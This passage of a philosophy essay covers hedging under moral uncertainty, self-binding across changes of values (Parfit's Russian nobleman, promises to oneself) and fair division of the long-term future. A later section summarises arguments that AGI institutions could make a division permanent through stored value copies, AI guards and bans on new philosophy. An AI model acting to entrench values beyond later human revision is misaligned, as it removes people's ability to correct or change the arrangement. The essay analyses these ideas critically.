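The result is stranger when the universe's possible size has no limit. Suppose the chance is 1/2 that its size is 2, 1/4 that it is 4, 1/8 that it is 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected size, which is therefore infinite. T2's agent would give up its share in every universe up to any given size in exchange for full control of all the larger ones. T1's agent would always prefer a higher cutoff, so it has no best deal to ask for. Whatever finite size astronomers report, T2's agent would have been willing to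 give up its share in a universe of that size.

Cotra compares this to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected prize although every possible prize is finite. She thinks the long-term worldview probably would have made the bargain, so it is fair to take some of its money, but she would not reduce its share to zero. She suggests that perhaps a quarter of a funder's money should follow fairness agreements of all kinds, and that only some of that quarter should depend on bargains imagined at the beginning of time. For the other agreements, her favourite starting point is what the staff of Open Philanthropy and its sister organisation GiveWell expected when they began this work around 2010. Wiblin objects that this seems arbitrary, and his objection seems right.

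*Beyond Astronomical Waste* discusses the stronger conclusion that, since a total utilitarian should have made such a deal, it might be rational for her to behave as if she had. The essay adds that she may reject this argument for various reasons. A good one is that people can use it to justify giving away any finite universe, including every one they could ever find themselves in. A policy of always sacrificing the present case for larger ones that never arrive is a poor guide to action, even if each step towards it looked like an improvement.

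Suppose, though, that Cora did adopt the simpler policy for two possible sizes before anyone knew the answer. When she learns that the universe is small, a naive chooser would drop the policy and a resolute one would spend all 50 units on T1. This differs from becoming certain of T1 in "Priorities", because the size of the universe is no evidence against T2. If she is resolute, she would give nothing to T2 even though she finds it as plausible as before. She would do so because the policy looked better on both theories when she adopted it, which is also the reason for keeping the deal after the weaker paper. This is a planning reason, and she would wrong nobody by ignoring it.

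A maximiser would not need the bargain. Cotra says that on the long-term worldview, the future is perhaps 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. If the theories share a scale, far more might be at stake on T2 than on T1 even if the universe turned out to be disappointingly small, in which case Cora would keep spending everything on T2.

Cotra also describes a more practical version, in which a funder agrees now on how to respond to what it later learns. If the risks from AI turn out to be larger or easier to reduce than the funder currently thinks, the long-term worldview will get more money, and otherwise it will get less. This agreement is made at a specific time and starts from the funder's actual credences, so nobody has to guess what anyone would have accepted at the beginning of the universe.

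## Can a person bind herself across a change of values?

Cora can plan for what she might learn, but she may also worry that one day she will simply stop caring. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian with this worry. The young man is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of her husband as "only his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

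### The document, the promise and the earlier self

By signing the document, the young man gave up, in Hohfeld's terms, the power to keep the land by his own decision and gave his wife a veto. She would have the veto even if she had promised nothing, but she could then consent to revoking the document whenever she liked. Her promise adds a duty to refuse. If she died first, her promise would end, but nobody could then revoke the document. The young man may also have a claim on the man he becomes. If so, the older man wrongs him just by asking for the land back, and would have done so even if he had never married or signed anything.

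Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, whatever the promises say. Parfit compares the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A person can lose this power when something clouds his judgement. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, he can't cancel the promise by begging for one. But Parfit stipulates that the Russian's wife doesn't think her husband's judgement is clouded, so she can believe that he is unable to release her only if she thinks that, in some sense, he isn't the person she made the promise to.

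Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly believe this. He says we can speak of an earlier and a later self when the psychological connections within a life have become weak. The wife made her promise to a young man who has, in a way, ceased to exist. She is like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children, because nobody can now release her from her promise.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit's case undermines itself, because Parfit also thinks it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away what that self would inherit. If he is the same self, the document is valid, but he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed her too, so her promise may no longer bind her. She may also no longer be his wife, since marriage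 vows end at death and Parfit likens the loss of the young man's ideals to a death.

Parfit could answer that all this is a matter of degree. The husband still has many of his old memories and traits, so perhaps the wife has some duty to refuse him and he has some power to cancel it. That may be true, but it doesn't help her much, since she has to either consent or refuse.

Part of the difficulty is that the young man tried to give away land he hadn't yet inherited. If he had already owned the estate, he could have handed it over the same afternoon, and his later self would have had no more reason to complain than the heirs of any generous man. English law gives no effect to a gift of property that the giver only hopes to inherit. Similarly, Cora can give away her first instalment when it arrives, but she can only make promises about the second until she receives it.

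### Promises to oneself

If the young man had been single, he might have promised himself that he would give up the land. In 1959, the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can have duties to himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out his three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
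3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If A and B are the same person, the first two premises imply that he can release himself, which the third denies. Singer concluded that someone who says he has promised himself to do something is only expressing his determination to do it.

Some philosophers reject the first or second premise. Daniel Kading pointed out that a dead person can't release anyone, yet the living still have duties to keep their promises to him. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, replies that this doesn't help, because people don't outlive themselves and then break promises to their dead selves. Parfit's successive selves don't supply the missing case, because if a change of ideals removes the self who received the promise, it also removes the self who made it. The wife's promise can survive her husband's transformation because she is still there to keep it,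 but no one would be left to keep a promise he had made to himself.

Kantians often reject the first two premises in another way, by saying that people have duties to respect and care for themselves that come with no rights and that nobody can waive. Muñoz objects that a duty nobody can demand or enforce is more like moral advice. Such duties would also be a poor model for a promise, since the Russian wants his later self to do a specific thing with a specific estate.

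Defenders of self-promises more often attack the third premise. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign can't be subject to his own laws, because he can repeal them whenever he likes. G. A. Cohen answered that the laws still bind him until he does. Connie Rosati applies the same reasoning to promises. If Ana promises to drive Ben to the airport, he could release her at any moment, but she is bound until he does. Similarly, someone who makes himself a promise must keep it until he releases himself.

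In *Promises to the Self*, Habib (2009) gives the example of an army paymaster, who owes herself her wages as literally as she owes the other soldiers theirs. He also mentions the duties of the clergy, which bind a priest even though most churches allow him to leave the priesthood. According to the Prindle Institute (2019), Habib treats the power to release oneself from a self-promise as evidence that such promises are genuine, since anyone who receives a promise can release the person who made it.

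These replies show that a self-promise is possible, but it may still be useless. In *The Importance of Self-Promises*, Rosati answers that someone who makes such a promise puts her authority over herself at stake, and so gives herself an additional motive to act. But if deciding to do something else is enough to release her, she can never break the promise.

In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab denies that people can release themselves so easily. He imagines Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother has ridiculed it. Francis later blames himself, which would make no sense if destroying the picture had also released him from his duty not to destroy it. Schaab discusses Yuliya Kanygina's proposal that a person releases herself only if she reflects on what she is doing and endorses it. On this proposal, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental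 drug out of bravado doesn't release himself, but a leading scientist does if she has carefully weighed the danger to herself against the value of the research.

This is the most convincing defence, but it doesn't give the Russian what he wants. If he thinks about his estate for a year and calmly decides to keep it, he meets Kanygina's condition just as the scientist does. If Cora promises herself that T1 will always get 60% of her money, the promise may protect T1 from her moods, but she can release herself from it once she has examined the philosopher's argument and found it sound.

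Schaab's own account might be stricter. He thinks people can owe things to themselves in a particular role, such as philosopher or athlete, and that only motives belonging to that role can release them. If a philosopher owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper, wanting to play video games doesn't release him. On this view, a socialist's duty to himself as a socialist might survive his wish for a comfortable life. But once he stops being a socialist, it is unclear whether there is still anyone in that role to whom he owes the duty.

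### Shares for past and future selves

Even if an earlier self can't hold a later one to a promise, the later self might owe the earlier one some consideration. In *Choosing for changing selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew describes his long indecision over whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour remaining childless, while the values he would acquire as a parent might favour adopting. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. He argues that a person should choose using a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

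Suppose the Russian reaches middle age without having signed anything. He can give away all of the estate, half of it or none. His young self would score these options 10, 7 and 0, his present self scores them 0, 7 and 10, and his future selves will agree with his present one. If the young self has weight *w*, the averages are 10*w*, 7 and 10(1 − *w*). The highest average comes from keeping everything if *w* is below 0.3, giving away half if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and giving away everything if it is above 0.7. At a weight of 0.2, he keeps the whole estate, just as he would if his young self had no weight. A weighted average therefore doesn't guarantee earlier selves a share, just as maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't guarantee one to theories, and it also requires a common scale.

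The proposal is more plausible for ideals and tastes than for beliefs. Cora's credence in T1 has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. If she gave her earlier self a quarter of the weight, she would act on a credence of 0.375 and spend 18.75 units of the second instalment on health care instead of 15. But her earlier self hadn't read the argument, and would presumably have wanted her to take it into account.

An earlier self seems to have a stronger case when it made sacrifices. Suppose Cora lived frugally at thirty and saved 20 units for a clinic, but at fifty she would rather buy a boat. Spending the money on herself seems shabby, more so than if she had inherited it. But she could have given it to the clinic at thirty. By keeping it, she left the decision to her later self, perhaps because she wasn't sure what she would want. This objection is weaker if the savings were in a pension she couldn't touch.

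Paul Schofield thinks people also owe it to their later selves not to harm their own futures or needlessly restrict their later choices. He uses the example of Parfit's Russian, whose wife thinks the old man betrays his younger self. Schofield thinks the young man wrongs his older self. The young man can't waive his duty, because it protects interests he doesn't have yet.

Schaab thinks this view forbids too much. If a person's relation to her future self is like her relation to a stranger, she may not be allowed to schedule a painful operation next month that will spare her many smaller pains later. He also objects that people's choices shape their interests, so a Russian who gives up his estate may never develop the landowner's outlook that would have made him resent the loss.

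### Guarding against the right kind of change

When Parfit first described the Russian in 1973, the young man called his older self only his "later self". Parfit added the word "corrupted" in the 1984 version. That word makes the young man's plan seem wiser, because a person has good reason to guard against corruption but usually no reason to guard against learning that he was wrong.

Suppose the Russian discovers that dividing the estate would leave each plot too small to feed a family, and that the peasants would do better with cheap leases. He has learned something his young self would have wanted to know. If he moves in different circles and gradually stops thinking about the peasants, his ideals have drifted. If he changes his mind because he has found that he likes being rich, his new wealth has corrupted him. Ageing can involve any of these changes. It can also bring new obligations,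 such as an invalid child to support, or take away the abilities he needs to judge the question.

One could ask whether the young man would have changed his mind if he had been given the same facts and enough time to consider them. Asking whether the middle-aged landowner is happy with the change doesn't help, because he may approve of it only because his values have changed. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, makes a similar point about people who approve of a government nudge after it has led them into an experience that changed their values. The young man's confidence isn't good evidence either, since it comes from the ideals in dispute.

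Predictability is a better clue, because Cora can't expect learning to lower her credence on average. If her credence in T1 is 0.6 but she expects it to average 0.3 after ten years on a high salary, there are two possibilities. Either other people's experience is evidence against T1, and she should lower her credence today, or she is predicting drift or corruption. The same is true of the Russian's expectation that his ideals will fade, insofar as they rest on beliefs.

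The political theorist Jon Elster wrote the classic study of self-binding, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast. For Elster, a person binds himself only if he sets up a causal process in the outside world, so a mere decision doesn't count. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says people use such devices to guard against passion, impatience and expected changes in their own preferences, among other things. The rope was a good device because Ulysses knew exactly what would tempt him and when the danger would be over. The Russian's document has to last for decades, and it will make it just as hard for him to keep the land for good reasons as for bad ones.

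His wife could judge whether he wants the land back because of drift or corruption, or because he has learned that the gift is a mistake. Suppose the first has a 0.3 chance of happening and the second a 0.2 chance, and that she misjudges the reason one time in five. By the young man's standards, keeping the land in the first case and losing it in the second are equally bad, each counting as a loss of 100.

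| Arrangement | Cost from drift or corruption | Cost from ignoring what he learned | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can revoke alone | 0.3 × 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Nobody can revoke | 0 | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| His wife decides on the merits | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 | 10 |

With these figures, the document alone was the better plan. By making his wife promise to refuse whatever happened, the young man raised the expected loss from 10 to 20. He would have been right to ask for the promise if learning were much less likely. With a 0.05 chance of learning, an irrevocable gift has an expected loss of 5, compared with 7 for relying on her judgement.

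### A resolution, a pledge and a trust

Suppose that, apart from her fund, Cora earns 40 units a year and decides to give 10% of this to health care because she finds T1 convincing. Three years later, she no longer finds it convincing. Whether anyone can object if she stops giving depends on how she made the commitment.

| What Cora did | Who has a claim to the next 4 units | Who could let her stop |
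|---|---|---|
| Made a private resolution | Nobody | She needs no release |
| Promised herself | At most Cora | Cora, after proper thought |
| Made a public pledge | Perhaps people who pledged because she did | Those people |
| Promised the money to a clinic | The clinic | The clinic |
| Put 40 units in an irrevocable trust for the clinic | The clinic, against the trustee | Nobody, since she has nothing left to do |

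The resolution is the weakest of these. Warburton observes in *Everyday philosophy on promises* that someone who thought he could end his obligations to other people by changing his mind wouldn't understand promising. But he can at least seem to release himself from a New Year's resolution. If Cora drops hers for no reason, she may be weak-willed, but no one else has lost anything they were owed.

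A public pledge is harder to classify. If she only announces what she intends to do, her audience may think less of her when she stops, but they have no right to the money. If Emil agrees to give 10% of his own salary on condition that she does the same, he has a claim that she continue. How hard a commitment is to abandon in practice doesn't determine whether it is owed to anyone. Fear of embarrassment may keep her giving when nobody has a claim, and she may easily break a promise to a clinic if nobody else knows about it.

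The wording of a pledge also determines which changes of mind it guards against. Giving What We Can, an organisation that collects such pledges, asks people to give at least 10% of their income to whichever organisations can use it best to help others. If Cora had made this pledge, she would have committed to how much she gives but not to T1's share of it. She could respond to the philosopher's argument by sending the 4 units to future generations, but she couldn't keep them to spend on the expensive holidays she had come to enjoy.

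The trust is the most secure arrangement because Cora has already parted with the money, not because it binds her will. If she changes her mind in the fourth year, the trustee still owes the clinic its 4 units, just as Ana's trustee still owes her 30 after the argument appears. But Cora could put only what she already had into the trust. She can promise the clinic the salary she will earn in the eighth year, but then she will have to pay it herself, and the clinic will be able to release her from the promise.

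A hedger who wants T1's share to outlast her belief in T1 must therefore give other people claims to the money, and their entitlement is what lasts. The clinic might later lose interest in poor patients and spend its income on cosmetic surgery. Cora could prevent this by setting up a charitable trust for the health care of the poor, but she would then have no say if she learned that the money was doing harm.

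She may have good reasons to accept that risk. A deal like the one in "Priorities" is worth more if she can be relied on to keep it, and she may not trust herself to be resolute. If she foresees that comfort will make her lose interest in T1, she can put its 30 units out of reach when the first instalment arrives. She has less reason to commit the second instalment in advance. If she does, and a sound argument lowers her credence to 0.3 before that instalment arrives, she will have to spend 30 units on health care when her rule would now give it 15.

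Cora could instead promise the second 30 units to someone who can release her, as the Russian could have left the decision to his wife. The clinic would be a poor choice because it has nurses to pay and will probably hold her to her word, however good the argument against T1 is. Ana would be better, provided she has nothing to gain from the money. Ana accepts T1, so she won't release Cora just because Cora has grown tired of giving. But Ana also reads philosophy, and the argument against T1 persuades her too when it appears.

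## Fixing a division of the future

Ana can release Cora from a promise only while Ana is alive and able to change her mind. People have often tried to make permanent arrangements, and others have usually undone them later. Some writers on the long-term future think it may not always be possible to undo such arrangements. They call an arrangement locked in if later people can't change it, or can change it only with great difficulty.

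Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in more broadly in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They say a feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers this definition because rulers who could change an arrangement might never want to. *What is lock-in?* lists several rival definitions, including one that requires only that a property of the world will very probably last for a very long time.

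The narrower definition is more useful for questions of justice. If everybody freely keeps a fair division for a million years, it counts as locked in under the broader definitions, even though nobody has lost the power to change it.

### How a division could become permanent

Finnveden and his co-authors base their argument on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. For example, founders who wanted to keep certain star systems wild forever could store an AI system that understands this aim in detail, with copies in many places and error correction to keep each copy exact. Other AI systems would do the guarding. If a guard met a hard case, or seemed to be drifting from the aim, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original and ask it what to do. It could also ask many copies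 with slightly different experiences and follow the majority.

An institution like this could still lose a war, but if it began with uncontested economic and military power, it could stop anyone else from building dangerous weapons or leaving for unclaimed space. The three authors think it could then last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of resources. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They add that a cautious institution might ban some kinds of philosophy, because its AI systems could change their values by thinking. Such a ban would help protect the founders' division by preventing anyone from making new arguments against it.

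MacAskill compares consulting the stored system to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He adds several other routes to permanence. Rulers might stop dying, or design heirs who share their values. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for forty more.

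All of this depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, and MacAskill isn't confident that it will happen. But he expects events this century to remove about a third of the present variance in how good the future could be.

### Sixty units for a theory

Suppose the founders control 100 distant star systems and are unsure about two moral theories, preservation and settlement. According to preservation, an untouched star system has great value in itself. According to settlement, star systems should be full of happy people. The founders have a credence of 0.6 in preservation and 0.4 in settlement, so they set up an AI institution to keep 60 star systems wild and 40 settled forever.

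A century later, the evidence supports credences of 0.1 and 0.9, but the institution still keeps 60 units wild. Suppose the theories share a scale, and a unit is worth 1 if it is used as the true theory recommends and 0 otherwise. The founders' division is now worth

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42,

while a proportional split with the new credences would be worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82. No one has a claim that would justify the difference. The founders owed preservation nothing, just as Cora owes nothing to T1.

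### Twenty units each

The founders could instead give Ana, Ben, Cora, Dara and Emil 20 units each, and make only those five titles permanent. In the table, each owner splits their units in proportion to their own credences.

| Owner | Units owned | First credence in preservation | Wild units at first | Credence a century later | Wild units a century later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.2 | 4 |
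| Ben | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Cora | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Dara | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Emil | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 | | 10 |

The use of the units changes as much as the evidence does, but each person still owns 20. The scheme has two levels. At the first, standing entitlements protect each owner from the others' changes of opinion. At the second, each owner hedges with her own units, which she needn't split proportionally. If all five followed My Favourite Theory, Ana, Ben and Cora would at first keep all their units wild, for the same total of 60, but a century later no units would be wild.

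The owners can also trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that trade between people with different moral views is the most likely way to reach a future that is nearly as good as possible. They doubt that everyone will agree, even with superintelligent advisers, because people start from different intuitions and would choose different ways of reflecting. But people who disagree may want different things from the same resources. If most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a few utilitarians want as much happiness as possible anywhere, the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Groups can sometimes share a place too. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who have plenty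 of both.

Such bargains don't always exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the gains to be small when each side always wants more resources and has very particular plans for them. People with similar views can also be bad trading partners. For example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

### Weaknesses of the two-level scheme

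In the example, the owners could easily act on the new evidence, because people can settle a wild star system whenever they like. If the evidence had instead raised everyone's credence in preservation to 0.9, the owners would have wanted 90 wild units, but 40 of those would already have been settled. The owners would still have their titles, but they could no longer choose to leave those 40 units wild.

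An owner can allow for this by waiting. Suppose Emil has a credence of *s* in settlement, will learn the truth within a century, and would lose a fraction *d* of the value of settling a unit if he waited that long. Settling the unit now is worth *s* in expectation. Waiting is worth

(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *sd*.

Even with a credence of 0.9 in settlement, he should wait if waiting would lose him less than a ninth of the value. But the scheme doesn't require him to wait, and whoever inherits his units will bear the consequences of his choice.

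Owners can also trade away their equality. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. According to *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), most people had little experience of shares and, during hyperinflation, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small number of insiders became enormously rich. The other owners might likewise sell cheaply to Dara if only she understood what a star system would be worth. Once she had more than half, her share might keep growing without further trades. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* cites an argument that, if growth keeps accelerating, whoever starts with over half of all resources will gain an ever larger fraction of output.

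*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests a cap that would prevent anyone from staking more than perhaps 10% of their eventual claim in early deals. If the other four each sold Dara 2 units, she would have 28. The cap must apply to a whole lifetime, because if each of them could sell 10% of what they had left every decade, after a century they would have 7 units each and Dara would have 72.

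The scheme also relies on owners continuing to reconsider their views. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a zealot might choose to become unshakeably certain of his religion. Under Bayes' rule, a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever the evidence. If Ana made herself certain of preservation, her 20 units would stay wild for as long as she lived, which might be for ever. If all five owners froze their first credences, the totals would stay at 60 and 40, repeating the founders' mistake. The way owners choose advisers could have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and that people may choose AI advisers in the same way.

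Taking Ana's units away for this reason would be hard, because a title that she keeps only while she reasons well gives a great deal of power to whoever judges her reasoning. The scheme could more easily stop her from freezing other people's beliefs, for instance by forbidding her to leave her units to an heir she has designed to be incapable of doubt.

Independent owners can threaten each other, too. Suppose Ben cares about animals and Dara doesn't. She could threaten to fill her units with mistreated animals unless he gives her 5 of his. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied this problem in depth, but they think it could undo most of the benefits of trade. If suffering is much worse than happiness is good, carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future.

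### Reasons to fix theories' shares anyway

The founders might distrust later opinion more than their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about ideas so catchy that considering them makes a person likely to adopt them. A dictator could also design citizens who agree with him. If such causes lowered credence in preservation to 0.1, a revisable division would give up 50 wild units for no good reason.

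The strength of this argument depends on how common manipulation would be. If the fall in credence reflects good evidence, keeping the founders' division loses 82 − 42 = 40 points, as before. If manipulation caused the fall, and good evidence would still support 0.6, the founders' division is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. Changing to 10 and 90 would be worth only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42, so keeping the old division gains 10 points. With these figures, the founders should fix the shares only if they think manipulation would cause more than 80% of changes this large. Somebody may also have manipulated the founders, in which case fixing the shares would preserve the damage. A limit on how fast the shares can change seems better. If at most 5 units could change use in a decade, the full change would take a century, which would give people time to find out why everyone had changed their minds.

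A second argument is that real parties need assurance. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If the value of resources to each country grows with their logarithm, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed

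√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

The countries could instead agree to take 5,000 units each, which is fifty times as many. But a country whose chance of winning rises above about 92% will prefer the race to an even split. So they have to make the deal early, and it is worth making only if both expect it to last when one pulls ahead. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later ones tend to reflect bargaining power.

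Enforcement is the weak point of a treaty to divide the future, since no greater power can compel either country to comply. The countries might grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or build a joint force commanded by AI systems built to enforce only the treaty. Nobody has tried such methods, and the country that fell behind would have to trust that they worked.

The shares in this deal belong to countries rather than moral theories, but a deal between real parties can still fix how they use something. Suppose a community of preservationists gives up its claim to the nearest stars, and a community of settlers promises in return to leave 60 distant units wild. The settlers must keep the promise even if their credence in preservation falls to zero, because the preservationists gave something up for it. But if the preservationists change their minds as well,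 they can release the settlers. The treaty should specify who inherits this power, because otherwise the last preservationist could die and leave nobody able to release the settlers.

People can also agree that their shares will vary with moral evidence. In one of the paper's examples, Adam agrees to pay Annie if AI systems conclude after extensive reflection that moral realism (roughly, the view that there are objective moral facts) is correct, and Annie agrees to pay Adam if they conclude that it is incorrect. Annie wants more resources if realism is correct because she would then be more motivated to do good with them. The evidence changes what each of them owns only because both agreed to this arrangement.

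The third argument concerns beings that no owner speaks for. Past reformers often succeeded because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, but as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, chickens can't go on strike. Future people might also design digital minds that never complain about being servants, even if their servitude is bad. When protecting such minds takes few resources, a small minority who care about them can bargain for it, but only if the owners include such a minority. If one person in ten cares, and the founders pick five owners at random, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five cares. With fifty owners, the chance is about half a percent.

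This is a good reason for a floor that no owner can remove. *Carving up the future* proposes agreeing on what to rule out while it is still unclear what future to aim for, such as immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. A ban on creating such minds would take very little from the five owners, and it would also block Dara's threat to Ben if it covered cruelty to animals. But the floor would exist for the sake of the beings it protected, so its size should depend on what they are owed, as with Cora's hens, and not just on the founders' credence in a theory. If scientists later established that a certain kind of digital mind feels nothing, there would be no reason to keep protecting it.

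### People not yet born

The two-level scheme protects five people. Suppose that after a century there are 50 people, and the 45 newcomers own only what the first five choose to give them. An equal division would give everyone 2 units. The newcomers never agreed to the titles, and saying that they would have doesn't bind them.

The founders can wrong newcomers by leaving them out, even if people who don't exist can't have claims. The newcomers' claims can begin when they come into existence, like those of people injured a century later by waste that Cora stored carelessly. The founders can foresee that there will be people with as good a claim to unmade resources as anyone else.

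A harder reply is that the owners would have had different children under a different division, so this one didn't leave any newcomer worse off. But a newcomer can have a complaint without being worse off. Someone born into slavery might never have existed without it, and she still has a claim to be free. The newcomer's complaint is that five people hold all of something that she needs and they didn't make.

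Dividing the units again whenever the population changes would let people gain units by copying themselves. If Ana made 95 copies, an equal division among the resulting 100 people would give the Anas 96 units. Requiring whoever creates a person to provide for her might solve this, but it could leave some children with very little through no fault of their own. If Ana has one child and Emil has eighteen, her child could inherit 20 units while his got about 1.1 each. Requiring parents to give each child at least 2 units would prevent shares this small by limiting Emil to ten children. That is a severe restriction on having a family, though a more reasonable one on making copies.

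### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson considered a similar question in a letter to James Madison from Paris in September 1789. He took it to be self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its fruits but not use it up or burden their successors. He argued that a man's land stops being his when he dies, and that his heirs receive it only because their society's laws give it to them. He then used mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so after about 19 years most of the people who had made a law would be dead. He concluded that every constitution and every law should expire by then, and that no generation should take on debts it couldn't repay in that time.

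Jefferson anticipated the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because factions, bribery and private interests get in the way. His point would apply much more strongly to an institution run by AI.

Madison replied in February 1790 that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements may owe something in return, such as repayment of a debt their parents took on to win a war of independence. He also warned that if property rights lapsed on a fixed date, their value would fall as the date approached and people would struggle violently over them. Both replies are good, but they support owners of farms and factories better than owners of untouched stars.

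Jefferson's calculation also assumes that people die. If the five owners are immortal, there will never be a time when half of them are dead, so his rule would let their division stand forever. A better version would count newcomers instead of deaths. If nobody dies and the population grows by 2% a year, newcomers will make up half of it after 35 years.

The common law limits the power of the dead more modestly. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, which dates from the seventeenth century, a gift of property is void unless it is certain to vest, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. The founder of Ana's trust couldn't have left the fund to the first of her descendants to live on Mars, because that person might move there centuries later. England now uses a fixed period of 125 years, and several American states have abolished the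 rule or greatly relaxed it.

The rule restricts conditions that take effect far in the future, but it doesn't limit how long a family can own something. If the founders gave Ana her 20 units outright, her descendants could keep them for a thousand years. The rule therefore mainly protects living owners from conditions set by dead ones, and does little for people who own nothing. It makes an exception for charities, so a charitable trust to keep 60 units wild could last indefinitely, although courts can often redirect a charity's money when its original purpose becomes impossible. The traditional period would never end if one of the people alive at the start never died.

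### Four devices for partial permanence

The founders don't have to choose between fixing everything and fixing nothing. The table compares four ways of making a division partly permanent.

| Device | Claims it protects | Claims it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved shares | Those of people not yet born, and of beings without an owner to speak for them | Those of people who arrive after the reserve runs out |
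| Expiry dates | Those of later people who want different terms | Those of whoever is weak when the terms expire |
| Amendment by supermajority | Those of present holders, against small or brief majorities | Those of anyone without a vote |
| Delay until after reflection | Those that people don't yet recognise | Those of people who need resources or a secure deal now |

Reserving shares is the most direct way to provide for newcomers. If the founders held back 50 units and gave the first five owners 10 each, the 45 people born later could have about 1.1 units each. Full equality would have required a reserve of 90, and if the population never stopped growing, no reserve would be large enough. Someone could lease out the reserved units in the meantime, as long as the tenants did nothing irreversible.

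Expiry dates have a partial precedent in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the signatories may not have agreed without the review, since they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought also lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. But terms renegotiated at expiry will reflect who is strongest at the time. If Dara has built up 72 units by then, the others may do worse than under the old terms, and everyone will have spent the last few years preparing for the negotiation. An expiry date is therefore safer for rules about how owners may use their units than for the titles themselves.

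The United States Constitution shows what a supermajority rule can and can't protect. Three quarters of the states must approve an amendment, but the founders limited this power in two ways. No state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, which gives each state an immunity in Hohfeld's sense. And before 1808, no amendment could change the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. That exception protected slave traders, while the people they sold had no vote. Among the fifty people, a three-quarters rule would do nothing for the 45 newcomers until they could vote. After that, they would be 90% of the voters and could take everything from the first five owners.

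Delay avoids deciding such questions too early. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. It compares this to a teenager who gets a good education before deciding what to do with her life. The wait could be long. AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming", according to the tagline of a Forethought post titled *How long is the long reflection?*

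The United States and China would lose their chance to agree on an even split if they waited until one of them was almost sure to win. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* therefore favours allowing some early deals, with safeguards such as a test of whether the parties understand what they are giving up. The parties could also agree that a later AI system may void a deal that was clearly foolish given what they knew when they made it. This would release someone who had sold her star systems without understanding what they were, but not someone who had made a sensible bet and lost.

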